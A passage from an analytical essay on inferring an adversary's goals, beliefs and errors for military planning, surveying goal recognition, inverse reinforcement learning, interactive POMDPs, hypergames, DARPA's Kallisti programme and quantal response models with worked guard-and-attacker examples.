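| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, looks best when evidence is scarce, partly because it named more goals as joint favourites. With 10 percent of the evidence, it named almost five, while the landmark method named 1.3. After adjusting for the number of goals named, the landmark method was ahead, by 39 percent to 28. GPT-4o hardly used the extra evidence. Newer models may well do better, and the prompt made these models give their scores before explaining their reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues left out false observations, so all these figures come from incomplete but accurate reports.

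Knowing how an agent breaks its tasks into steps can help identify its goal early in a plan. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) combines probabilities with this kind of knowledge, which is similar to what a plan library contains. On a standard set of problems, the method's top three candidates included the true goal 65 percent of the time after a tenth of the plan, compared with 30 percent for an earlier method. Both methods reached 100 percent by the time 30 percent of the plan was observed. But the plans averaged fewer than ten actions, and most of the goals required different actions almost from the start.

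Results like these may overstate how well goal recognition works against an enemy who varies his methods. Researchers usually generate test problems with the same few planning programs, which tend to reach a given goal in similar ways. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues instead generated five different plans for each goal and ran the landmark method on all five. With half the actions visible, its answers were right 90 percent of the time if recognising at least one of the five plans counted as success, but 54 percent if it had to recognise all five. With a tenth visible, the figures were 57 and 13 percent. With every action visible, varying the plans made little difference.

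Real observations are also noisy. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) used imprecise position readings of cars at roundabouts and pedestrians at intersections to predict which exit each would take. Their program learns from past tracks how people move towards different exits. For each possible exit, it generates complete routes that fit the positions recorded so far, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the quality of the fit into a probability. At places that were not in its training data, the exit it ranked first was correct 71 percent of the time for cars and 66 percent for pedestrians.

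Cars going to different exits follow the same curve for most of the way, so a good observer should stay undecided until they turn off. Anschel and Keren therefore also measured how often a program gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 92 percent. Their program did this 14 percent of the time for cars and 17 percent for pedestrians, while an older method that used a handwritten model of how people move did it 30 percent of the time for cars and 48 percent for pedestrians. They report still higher rates for a standard neural-network classifier, but those rates cannot be right as defined, because they and the classifier's share of correct answers add up to more than 100 percent. A confident error is usually worse for a commander than an admission of doubt, because he may move his reserves in response to the error.

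Before a program can match moves to goals, it has to extract the moves from sensor data. Radar often loses the ground vehicles it is tracking, leaving short fragments of track that could each belong to any of several vehicles. *Top-Down Abduction for Behavior Detection in GMTI Data* (Crossman, 2011) describes a program that starts from a behaviour the user is worried about and looks for fragments that could fit together to form it, rather than trying to follow every vehicle all the time. On simulated data, this greatly reduced the number of fragments wrongly joined together, but somebody has to think of the behaviour before the program can look for it.

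Blue can also go looking for evidence. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), an observer that chose its movements to learn as much as possible did much better than one that moved at random or one that simply searched for the agent and followed it. It also treated failing to see the agent as evidence, which ordinary methods ignore. Suppose Blue has a drone over the north road that would spot a passing column 80 percent of the time, and the drone sees nothing. Using the figures from the north-road example, the chance that the column is heading for the bridge falls from a third to 13 percent, and the chance that it is heading for the town rises to 49 percent.

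### Inferring what the enemy values

Ramírez and Geffner's method needs Red's possible goals and costs as inputs. If Blue does not know what Red cares about, it can try to infer this from Red's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described the full set of rewards that would make a given behaviour optimal.

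That set is usually large. In the two-site example, suppose Blue guards A 80 percent of the time, and Red attacks B every time for a month. Red would find A unguarded 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent, so attacking B makes sense as long as Red values A at no more than four times B. That is true of the Red in the original table, who gains 4 from A and 1 from B, of the Red who wants publicity and gains 1 from A and 4 from B, and even of a Red who values neither site. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that, in general, a reward of zero everywhere can explain any behaviour.

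The difference matters once Blue changes its plan. If Blue starts guarding A only half the time, the first Red will switch to A, while the publicity-seeking Red will keep attacking B. Blue could not have learned which Red it was facing by watching the same behaviour for another month. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows more generally that it can be impossible to recover a player's exact rewards from one fixed pair of strategies, however well the observer knows them.

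Blue could learn more by varying the situation. Guarding A half the time for a week would show whether Red values A more than B, but if Red does, Blue would lose 2 per attack instead of 0.8. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can be enough to predict what it will do in a new one, even if its exact rewards remain unknown.

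Red's mistakes are informative too, if Blue knows how Red makes them. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if an agent chooses better actions more often, in a known proportion, then how often it chooses each action determines its rewards, except for an unknown value attached to each position. For instance, Blue could add to its estimate of Red's rewards a bonus of 5 for reaching a crossroads and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the two cancel out on any route through the crossroads, and Blue's predictions stay the same. This leaves much less ambiguity than in the two-site case, but few enemies make mistakes in a pattern that Blue knows exactly.

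In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019) proposed a test for whether an enemy radar chooses its signals and beams to get the best result within its limits. The test comes from economics, where it shows whether a shopper's purchases at different prices fit any consistent set of preferences. Blue's probing signals take the place of the prices, and the radar's responses take the place of the purchases. If the responses are consistent, Blue can estimate the radar's objective. The estimate is a set of possible objectives, because any change to the values placed on the options that keeps them in the same order leads to the same choices (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, 2025).

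### When the enemy knows it is being watched

*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) uses the term keyhole recognition for cases where the agent is unaware of the observer, such as a researcher predicting which exit a driver will take from a roundabout. In intended recognition the agent knows about the observer, and in obstructed recognition it also deliberately interferes. Albrecht and Stone found that the vast majority of methods assume an unaware agent, which is seldom a safe assumption in war.

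An enemy can make its plan harder to infer by hiding its goal. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) describes plans that, as far as the observer can tell, remain consistent with at least a chosen number of goals. In the north-road example, a column that wanted to hide its destination would look for a road with about the same Δ for all three goals. Blue's probabilities would then stay at a third each, and Blue would at least know that it had not identified the destination.

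It is harder to hide a destination from an observer that learns from earlier trips. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent travel to its destination 400 times while a neural network predicted that destination from about half of each route. The network had been trained on routes that weren't meant to deceive, so evasive ones fooled it at first. But it received the true destination after every trip and soon learned to recognise evasive routes that stayed the same. An agent that anticipated what the network would learn, and kept changing its routes in response, kept the predictions uncertain with only slightly longer journeys.

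An enemy that misleads, like the column taking a detour to the town, leaves Blue confident in the wrong answer. Inverse reinforcement learning is also vulnerable to deception. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), an adversary used it to infer which of several agents was the most important. The adversary chose correctly when the agents behaved normally, but a small amount of deception made it choose a decoy.

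In principle, Blue can correct for a misleading enemy by changing the likelihoods. The 27 percent for the town is based on the assumption that a column going there has no reason to take the north road. If Blue thinks such a column would always take that road to mislead, the likelihood rises to 100 percent, and the town and the bridge end up at about 40 percent each. To choose a figure between 27 and 100, Blue has to judge how likely Red is to bluff, which depends on what Red expects Blue to conclude from a column on the north road.

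## How can a model represent what the enemy believes?

Red's expectation of what Blue will conclude is a belief about a belief, which the plan-recognition formulas do not represent. Ramírez and Geffner's method compares routes on the observer's own map, but Red chooses its route using its own beliefs about the terrain, which may be wrong. If Red's scouts have missed a minefield, Red will drive into it. If they have reported one that does not exist, Red will take a longer route to avoid it, and a Blue observer with an accurate map may conclude that Red is heading somewhere else.

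In the two-site example, Blue can guard only one site, and Red gains 4 from an unguarded A and 1 from an unguarded B. Let b be the probability Red assigns to the guard being at A. Red expects to gain 4 × (1 − b) by attacking A and b by attacking B, so it should attack B when b is above 0.8. Red's choice of site therefore depends on where it believes the guard is, and the guard's real position affects only what Red gains when it arrives.

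### What a decoy has to achieve

Blue can try to raise b. Suppose it puts tents, dummy vehicles and a busy radio at A and sends the real guard to B. If the decoy works, Red attacks B, meets the guard, and Blue loses nothing. If the decoy fails, Red attacks an empty A and Blue loses 4. If Blue assigns probability f to the decoy working, its expected loss is 4 × (1 − f).

Blue can already hold its average loss to 0.8 by guarding A at random 80 percent of the time. The decoy plan has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − f), where f is the probability Blue assigns to Red being fooled, so it does better only if Blue is more than 80 percent sure that Red is fooled. The expected loss is 0.4 if Blue is 90 percent sure and 1.2 if it is 70 percent sure, in which case guarding at random would be better.

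Both thresholds happen to be 80 percent, but they apply to different beliefs. Red has to be more than 80 percent sure that the guard is at A, and Blue has to be more than 80 percent sure that Red is that sure. A decoy that only half convinces Red is no use, because if Red thinks there is a 60 percent chance of troops at A, it will still attack A, where it expects to gain 1.6, compared with 0.6 at B.

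Red's starting belief also matters. If Red expects Blue to follow the 80–20 mix, b starts at exactly 0.8 and Red has no preference between the sites. Any believable sign of troops at A will then send Red to B, and a decoy that looks fake will send Red to A.

### How many steps ahead people think

One way to estimate f is to consider how deeply Red reasons about Blue. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. For example, a level-0 Red might attack whichever site is worth more.

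| Level | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red attacks A | A is worth more |
| 1 | Blue guards A | Red will go for A |
| 2 | Red attacks B | The guard will be at A |
| 3 | Blue guards B | Red will avoid A |
| 4 | Red attacks A | The guard will be at B |

The decoy is a level-3 plan. It fails against a level-4 Red, who sees through it, and against a level-0 Red, who never looks at it. Blue therefore does best when it thinks exactly one step further than Red. Blue cannot tell from a single attack on A which kind of Red it faces, because the least and most sophisticated Reds in the table both attack A.

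Experiments suggest that people usually stop after a step or two of reasoning about what others will do. In a game that the economist Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to average 50 picks 33, and one who expects them to pick 33 picks 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. Few of Nagel's players started near 0, and many chose numbers around 33 or 22. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong later proposed a "cognitive hierarchy" model, in which each player assumes the others are a mix of people who reason fewer steps, and found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted many games.

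In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) describes an experiment in which people searched for an object that someone had hidden in one of four boxes. They tended to skip the box that stood out most, apparently because they thought the hider would expect them to look there first.

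De Weerd and colleagues also tested how much each extra level of reasoning about an opponent helps. They had simulated players compete in rock-paper-scissors, two five-move variants of it, and a multi-round bidding game. A first-order player considers what its opponent believes and wants, and a second-order player also considers that its opponent may be doing the same. Both clearly beat players who could not reason as deeply, but adding a third order helped much less.

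In all four games, a player can guarantee an average score of zero by choosing at random, so the deeper players could win only by exploiting patterns in their opponents' play. The same paper describes a rock-paper-scissors contest for computer programs in which the random strategy earned only an average score. The program that won in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponent's moves and allowed for the possibility that the opponent was doing the same.

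Blue can also try to infer an opponent's depth of reasoning from its moves. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) does this for a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a less valuable rabbit alone. Simulated hunters who reasoned only a little about their partner went for the rabbit, while those who reasoned further cooperated on the stag. Yoshida and colleagues could identify a simulated hunter's depth after about 60 moves.

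A guerrilla leader may never make sixty comparable decisions, and he may reason more deeply after a defeat, whereas the simulated hunters kept the same depth throughout. Laboratory players are also not much like a commander with a staff and several days to think. Still, if the laboratory results carry over even roughly, modelling Red to a depth of two or three will give Blue most of the possible benefit.

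### Putting the enemy's beliefs inside the plan

Level-k reasoning does not specify how Red's beliefs change as its scouts report. A fuller method builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan without seeing the true state of the world. The planner assigns a probability to each possible state. After every action and observation, it updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the highest expected reward over the time ahead.

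*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends this to settings with other planners, and illustrates the idea with a game about a tiger. An agent faces two doors, and gains 10 points for opening the one that hides a prize but loses 100 for opening the one that hides a tiger. It can give up 1 point to listen for a growl, but 15 percent of the time the growl seems to come from the wrong side. Opening a door is worth the risk only if the agent is at least 90 percent sure where the tiger is. One growl makes it 85 percent sure, and two growls from the same side make it 97 percent sure.

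When a second agent plays the same game, the tiger moves to a random side whenever either agent opens a door, and everything the first agent has heard becomes useless. An ordinary POMDP treats the second agent as noise, with a fixed chance each turn that it will open a door. An interactive POMDP estimates what the second agent has heard so far and uses this to predict when it will be confident enough to open a door. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi showed that plans made this way are never worse than those from an ordinary POMDP and are usually better.

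An interactive state extends the usual state by combining the physical situation with a model of the other agent, which covers its beliefs, preferences, senses and possible actions. Those beliefs can include a model of the first agent, so they are nested. The nesting ends at level 0, where an agent has beliefs only about the physical world. In the two-site example, a level-0 Red assigns a probability to the guard being at A. A level-1 Blue has beliefs about how sure Red is of that, and a level-2 Red has beliefs about how sure Blue is that the decoy has worked.

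After planting its decoy, Blue would update its beliefs in a fixed order. It would first predict what Red has probably done since, such as sending a patrol past A. It would then work out what that patrol would have seen and how Red would have revised b as a result. Finally, it would check these predictions against its own observations. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly alter another's beliefs, so Blue can change Red's beliefs only by changing something Red can observe. If fog kept the patrol from seeing the decoy, b would not change.

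This takes a great deal of computing. If Blue considers M possible models of the other side at each level, a plan with l levels of nesting requires solving roughly M^l ordinary POMDPs. Ten models would mean 10 POMDPs for one level, 100 for two and 1,000 for three, and even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, a 2012 paper, adds that the work grows exponentially with the number of time steps planned ahead. It recommends sampling some of the possibilities rather than working through all of them, but says computation would still be a major problem.

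Deeply nested beliefs are difficult even to write down. Red's belief about the guard is one number, b. Blue's belief about b is a curve that gives the probability of each value from 0 to 1. Red's belief about Blue's belief must give a probability for every possible curve, and describing a curve can take any number of parameters. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) proves that beliefs nested this deeply cannot, in their general form, assign a probability to everything they should cover. In practice, a programmer has to restrict them to simple shapes.

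*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a version that needs much less computation to model the opponent. The amount grows only in proportion to the depth, because each level is solved once and reused by the levels above. But the modelled opponent chooses its actions based on the true state of the world. A Red modelled this way always knows where the guard is, so no decoy could fool it. The shortcut may suit a driver or a ball player whose surroundings are in plain view, but it leaves out Red's possible false beliefs, which Blue needs to calculate.

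In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, Kott and Ownby wrote that techniques for modelling how an adversary perceives a situation and reflects on its opponent had matured dramatically. The mathematics did mature, but the computation it requires grows exponentially, which still limits it to small problems or rough approximations. The commander at the four buildings, with 20 to 40 enemy teams to think about, could not use the full method.

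Interactive POMDPs model other agents much as game theory does, since their models match Harsanyi's types, each with its own beliefs and payoffs. But Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi dropped the requirement of equilibrium, because a game may have several equilibria and an equilibrium does not specify what a player should do when the opponent departs from it. Without equilibrium, Blue loses its guarantee. Its plan is only as good as its model of Red, and a Red who reasons one level deeper can surprise it. More computing power would not entirely remove this weakness, because a perfect reasoner would have to model an opponent who is modelling that same reasoner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

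### When the two sides are playing different games

So far Blue and Red have disagreed about where the guard is but agreed on which targets exist. The operational researcher Peter Bennett dropped the assumption that both sides see the same options when he introduced hypergames in 1977. In a hypergame, each side has its own version of the game, with its own list of players, options and preferences, and may not realise that the other side's version is different. The analyst works out what each side would choose in its own version, then combines those choices to find the outcome.

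Because the bridge worth 3 is missing from Blue's table, Blue keeps to its 80–20 mix and never guards the bridge. Red has noticed the bridge but assumes that Blue has too, so it plays the equilibrium of the three-target game, attacking A with probability 3/7 and the bridge with probability 4/7. Blue's expected loss is (3/7 × 0.8) + (4/7 × 3), or about 2.1. If Blue had known about the bridge and guarded it with probability 3/7, its expected loss would have been about 1.7.

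If Red realises that Blue has overlooked the bridge, it will attack only the bridge, and Blue will lose 3 every time. So overlooking the bridge adds about 0.3 to Blue's loss, and Red's knowing about it adds another 0.9. Analysts call the second situation a higher-level hypergame, because one side now has a belief about the other side's version of the game. The extra loss gives Blue a reason to hide its oversights, if it can discover them.

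Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the method to the fall of France in a 1979 study. In the Allied version of the game, Germany could attack the fortified Maginot Line or come through the Belgian plain, as it had in 1914. The sensible reply was to hold the line and send the best mobile forces north into Belgium. The German version included a third option, an armoured thrust through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, between the Maginot Line and the plain. In May 1940 the Allies moved north, which was the sensible reply in their version of the game. German tanks crossed the Meuse at Sedan and reached the Channel within about ten days, cutting off the armies in Belgium.

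The analysis explains how competent French generals could choose well and still lose disastrously, without assuming that the Germans were lucky. But Bennett and Dando knew the outcome when they wrote down the two games, and anyone can explain a surprise afterwards by leaving the decisive move out of the loser's list of options. The French had not entirely forgotten the Ardennes, but they expected tanks to take so long to get through that reserves would arrive in time. A hypergame can represent that as a mistaken payoff instead of a missing option. The two mistakes need different remedies, because better maps and timings might have corrected the payoff, while someone would have had to think of a missing option.

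As a forecasting tool, a hypergame is more useful for finding gaps in Red's picture of the situation than in Blue's. Blue can check which of its options Red seems not to have considered, but it cannot list the options it has missed itself. A red team of Blue officers, told to look for those options, might find a few.

### Reading the enemy's estimate from its reactions

Interactive POMDPs predict Red's belief from what Red has probably seen. Inverse filtering also uses what Red then does. A filter is a rule for updating an estimate with each new measurement, as a radar does when tracking an aircraft. Krishnamurthy, who used a test for cognitive radars to look for an enemy's objectives, worked on inverse filtering with Muralidhar Rangaswamy and others. Blue knows its own position. Red measures that position imperfectly, updates its estimate and acts on it. Blue observes the action, perhaps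 also imperfectly, and infers Red's estimate from it.

Suppose that a Red drone flies over A twice while the decoy is there. The drone reports troops 80 percent of the time when troops are present and 20 percent of the time when the site is empty, and the decoy looks exactly like troops. Red starts out undecided, with b at 50 percent. Blue does not know what the drone reported, but it can work out the possibilities:

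| Passes that reported troops | Chance of this | Red's belief that A is guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 64% | 94% |
| One | 32% | 50% |
| None | 4% | 6% |

Red will attack B only in the first case, because that is the only case where b is above 80 percent. The chance that the decoy has worked is therefore 64 percent. If Blue had to decide now, it should leave the real guard at A, because its expected loss would be 0.64 with the guard at A and 1.44 with the guard at B.

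Then Blue sees Red moving mortars towards B. Blue estimates that Red would do this 90 percent of the time before an attack on B and 15 percent of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the decoy has worked rises to 91 percent. Blue can now move the guard to B with an expected loss of 0.34, provided Red does not see the move. If the mortars had not moved, the chance would have fallen to 17 percent and the guard should have stayed at A. Averaged over both cases, waiting for Red's reaction reduces Blue's expected loss from 0.64 to 0.28.

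The calculation needs inputs that Blue may not have, especially Red's starting belief and the accuracy of Red's drone. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy also considered how to estimate the accuracy of an enemy's sensor from the enemy's actions. The number of beliefs Red might hold also grows quickly. If the guard moves between passes, the order of the reports matters as well as the number, so ten passes could leave Red with any of 1,024 beliefs. Red can also change the 15 percent figure, by sending mortars to B precisely because Blue is watching them.

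### DARPA's Kallisti programme

In 2018 DARPA started COMPASS, a programme to develop software that would infer an adversary's intent from how it responds. The software was meant for the "gray zone", where states compete by force or pressure without fighting a conventional war. Defense News' *DARPA to use artificial intelligence to help commanders in ‘gray zone’ conflicts* (2018) gave China's conduct in the South China Sea as an example.

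*Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director’s Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) describes ARL Battlespace, an Army wargame for testing such reasoning, in which people and programs play on mixed teams. The game omits most terrain detail so that researchers can concentrate on decisions. One example scenario is a simple deception that requires a program with a theory of mind. In their pilot experiment, the researchers only analysed how people played and trained simple agents on those players' moves.

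Kallisti is DARPA's most direct attempt to model what an enemy believes. The agency first announced it on 9 December 2024 as *Theory of Mind*, in a notice that didn't request proposals. The formal solicitation, *Kallisti* (2025), followed on 6 February 2025. In it, DARPA sought an "algorithmic theory of mind" that would model what an adversary believes about its surroundings, how it weighs risks and rewards, and the strategies it uses to get what it wants. People and algorithms would then explore possible courses of action together in simulation.

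DARPA also wanted to detect when an adversary changes its strategy. According to its *Kallisti Proposers Day Announcement* (2025), the programme would break a strategy into "basis vectors", standard components that can be combined in different amounts. A strategy might, for example, be 70 percent probing and 30 percent delay. If the mixture shifted to equal parts over a month, Blue would have a warning even if it had never seen that exact strategy.

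It is less clear whose beliefs DARPA had in mind. The January announcement refers to the awareness of an adversarial "platform", which in military usage normally means a ship, aircraft or vehicle. The December notice is about helping national security decision-makers deter adversaries or offer them incentives while avoiding unwanted escalation. The first version of the solicitation also mentioned deterrence and "compellence", or pressing an enemy to act, but DARPA had removed those words by 26 February. Estimating what a ship's crew has detected is a much narrower problem than estimating what a government believes, and success at one would be little evidence of success at the other.

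All the public information about Kallisti describes what DARPA asked for. Proposals were due on 4 April 2025, and DARPA expected to choose several teams for 30 months of work in sprints of 12, 6 and 12 months, with each team having to meet the goals of one sprint before starting the next. A listing of DARPA's solicitation on a contracts website gives no award date, and as of early December 2026 DARPA does not appear to have announced a winning team, a test or a result. The work may have started without an announcement, since part of the programme's description is controlled information, which companies had to request separately (Keller, 2025, *Wanted*). Even if the work had begun on the day proposals were due, it would not finish until October 2027.

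In May 2026 DARPA also asked for proposals for DISCORD, a programme to generate varied tactics that adversaries cannot accurately predict. DARPA has not announced any connection between DISCORD and Kallisti. If both succeeded, an enemy with its own version of DISCORD would be a hard test for Kallisti.

A more basic difficulty is that Kallisti's teams would have to estimate beliefs, rewards and strategies together, from the same behaviour. The decoy calculation took Red's payoffs as known. On those payoffs, an attack on B means that Red was more than 80 percent sure the guard was at A. But if Red wants publicity, and gains 1 from A and 4 from B, it will attack B whenever it is more than 20 percent sure the guard is at A. Blue could see that attack, conclude that its decoy had worked, and rely on it again against an enemy who had hardly noticed it. Red's commander might also have attacked B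 only because he had gone there the last time.

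## How can habit, fear and error be built into a prediction?

If Red's commander returns to B because he went there last time, Blue can predict his move without knowing what he believes. Habit is one reason an enemy often doesn't make the move that theory recommends. A tired commander may also misjudge which site is the better target, and a frightened team may stay away from both.

### Habits in rock, paper, scissors

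Habits are easy to detect in rock, paper, scissors because the equilibrium is to play at random. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (Brockbank and Vul, 2020), 58 pairs of students each played 300 rounds together. If everyone had played at random, the luckier player in each pair would have finished about 11 wins ahead on average. The actual gap averaged 19, so some players must have found patterns in their opponents' moves.

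The students probably noticed steady preferences in their opponents' play. A player who spots a short-lived pattern should win several rounds in a row before the opponent changes, but Brockbank and Vul found little sign of such streaks. Brockbank and Vul also calculated how well an ideal opponent who knew each player's patterns could have done. The most revealing pattern combined a player's last switch (for example, from rock to paper) with whether it had won. An opponent who used it would have won by much more than a typical student did.

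That calculation makes people look more predictable than they are, because it finds and scores patterns on the same rounds. Even someone who rolled a die for every move would, in hindsight, seem beatable by about 15 rounds, just because they happened to throw one shape more often. For the most revealing pattern, the figure would be about 44. A fair test would find the patterns in the early rounds and score them on the later ones.

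Players can also break a habit once an opponent starts to exploit it. *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) describes experiments in which programs exploited regularities in people's moves, and people counteracted this when the regularities were simple. It also concludes that people have quite limited ability to predict others from patterns of behaviour alone. A computer could therefore find habits that a staff would miss, but it would need a record of many moves. A guerrilla leader who attacks twice a month would take more than 12 years to supply 300.

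### Choosing better options more often

Errors can be easier to model than habits, because people tend to make small mistakes more often than serious ones. In a quantal response model, the probability that Red chooses an option is proportional to exp(λU), where U is Red's expected payoff from that option and λ (lambda) sets how reliably Red picks the better option. If λ is 0, Red chooses at random, and as λ grows, Red comes closer to always choosing the best option. When λ is 2, Red is about 7.4 times as likely to choose an option as one whose expected payoff is 1 lower. Ramírez and Geffner's formula for recognising goals has the same form, with β in place of λ.

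*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied this idea to both players. Each player makes errors and expects the other to make them too. As the errors shrink toward zero, the result approaches an ordinary equilibrium.

In the two-site example, suppose that only Red makes errors and that it has watched Blue long enough to know how often each site is guarded. Blue's 80–20 mix makes the two sites equally attractive to Red, so Red attacks each half the time whatever λ is, and Blue still loses 0.8.

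Now suppose that λ is 2 and Blue guards A 86 percent of the time. Red expects to gain 0.56 at A and 0.86 at B:

Chance that Red attacks A = exp(2 × 0.56) / (exp(2 × 0.56) + exp(2 × 0.86)), or about 35 percent

Blue's expected loss = 0.35 × 0.56 + 0.65 × 0.86, or about 0.75

This is the best Blue can do against such a Red. Blue's loss falls only slightly because Red responds to Blue's change. If Blue guarded A every night, a Red with λ = 2 would attack B 88 percent of the time, and Blue would lose 0.88 on average.

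Blue also has to estimate λ, and the table shows Blue's expected loss if that estimate is wrong. The three columns show Blue's best plans against a Red that makes no errors, a Red with λ = 2, and a Red with λ = 0.5.

| Red's true λ | Guard A 80% | Guard A 86% | Guard A 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
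| No errors | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Underestimating Red is more dangerous than overestimating it. If Blue sets λ too low, it can lose more than the guaranteed 0.8, whereas setting λ too high keeps it close to the 80–20 mix and only misses some of the possible saving. The 86 percent plan beats the 80–20 mix if the true λ is below about 4.6.

### When small errors do great harm

In a zero-sum game, Red's errors can only help Blue, but errors can hurt Blue when Red is the publicity-seeker who gains 1 from A and 4 from B. If that Red never made mistakes, Blue could guard A just over 20 percent of the time. B would then be a slightly better target than A, so Red would always attack it, and Blue would lose only about 0.2.

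But the two sites would be almost equally attractive to Red, so a Red with λ at 2 would attack A about half the time. Because A is nearly undefended, Blue's expected loss would be 1.7. Blue could cut this to 0.57 by guarding A half the time instead. If Red turned out to be perfectly rational, the change would increase Blue's expected loss by about 0.3, which is much less than the reduction of about 1.1 if λ is 2.

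Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found the same weakness in plans for placing decoys on a computer network. A plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker left several targets equally attractive to the attacker, and worked as predicted only if the attacker chose the one that suited the defender. Quantal plans did better in all 36 combinations of six assumed and six true values of λ, though by less than half a point on a loss of about 77. When the vulnerabilities were scored by an older standard, the rational plan did about 17 points worse than predicted.

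They also tested a fixed plan, designed for λ = 2, against 18 simulated attackers, many of which did not follow the quantal formula. It did better than the rational plan against 12, about the same against two and slightly worse against four. The four included attackers that usually picked the single best target and otherwise chose completely at random. So, at least in simulation, the quantal plan can still work when its model of Red's errors is wrong, but it is not always the better choice.

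### Tests on people

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on people recruited online in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. Players saw eight gates, with three guards behind them, and chose one to open. They knew the reward and penalty at each gate and the probability that it was guarded. In six of seven sets of payoffs, the defender's strategies based on quantal response did significantly better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and in all seven they beat a worst-case strategy.

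Yang and colleagues had estimated λ as 0.76 from one set of data and 0.55 from another, and the two resulting strategies performed about equally well. A more elaborate psychological model, based on prospect theory, did worse. In prospect theory, people exaggerate small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains.

But some of the players' errors had a pattern. Yang and colleagues gave extra weight to the least-guarded gate, on the theory that people are drawn to the target where they are most likely to succeed. This improved the defender's results in two of four further sets of payoffs and made no clear difference in the other two.

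These players were playing for cents and learned their results only at the end, so they could not adapt. Researchers have since built related models of poachers, who can adapt.

A good fit is weak evidence for quantal response in its most general form. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the theory can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind if the analyst has enough freedom in choosing how errors arise. The formula with a single λ is easier to refute. For instance, it predicts that Red will divide its attacks evenly when Blue guards A 80 percent of the time, so no value of λ could explain Red attacking A only one time in ten.

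The value of λ also depends on the scale of the payoffs, so Blue cannot treat it as a personality trait to be measured once and used everywhere. Doubling all the payoffs in the table without changing Red's behaviour would halve λ. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) estimates λ for language models, but treats it only as a summary of how sharply their choices follow payoffs.

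The formula does help when Blue's figures are rough. A perfectly rational Red switches from always attacking A to always attacking B when Blue goes from guarding A 79 percent of the time to 81 percent. With λ at 2, Red's chance of attacking A falls only from 52 to 48 percent. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that when players make errors and dislike risk, small mistakes in the payoffs change their strategies only slightly, whereas equilibrium strategies can change abruptly.

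### Evolving a model of each fighter

Quantal response treats fear as just another source of error. Behavior Evolution and Extrapolation (BEE), software built for DARPA's RAID programme, was an attempt to model fear directly. *Real-Time Agent Characterization and Prediction* (Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues, 2007) describes how BEE estimated the personality of each unit in a street battle and used the estimate to predict where the unit would go.

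BEE represents the battlefield as a grid covered with digital "pheromones", named after the scents that ants use to coordinate. Each is a number that shows how strongly something is present at a spot, such as living Blue soldiers, casualties, gunfire, cover or a road. Simulated fighters move towards some pheromones and away from others.

How they respond depends on their personality. Each has seven desires, scored from −1 to +1: to protect Red, protect Blue, protect civilians, protect important sites, avoid combat, avoid detection and survive. Each also has two lasting dispositions, irritability and cowardice, which determine how easily it becomes angry or afraid. Anger makes it more likely to move, shoot and expose itself, and fear makes it less likely to. Both emotions fade if nothing renews them. Parunak and colleagues chose anger and fear because military experts named them as the most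 important emotions in combat.

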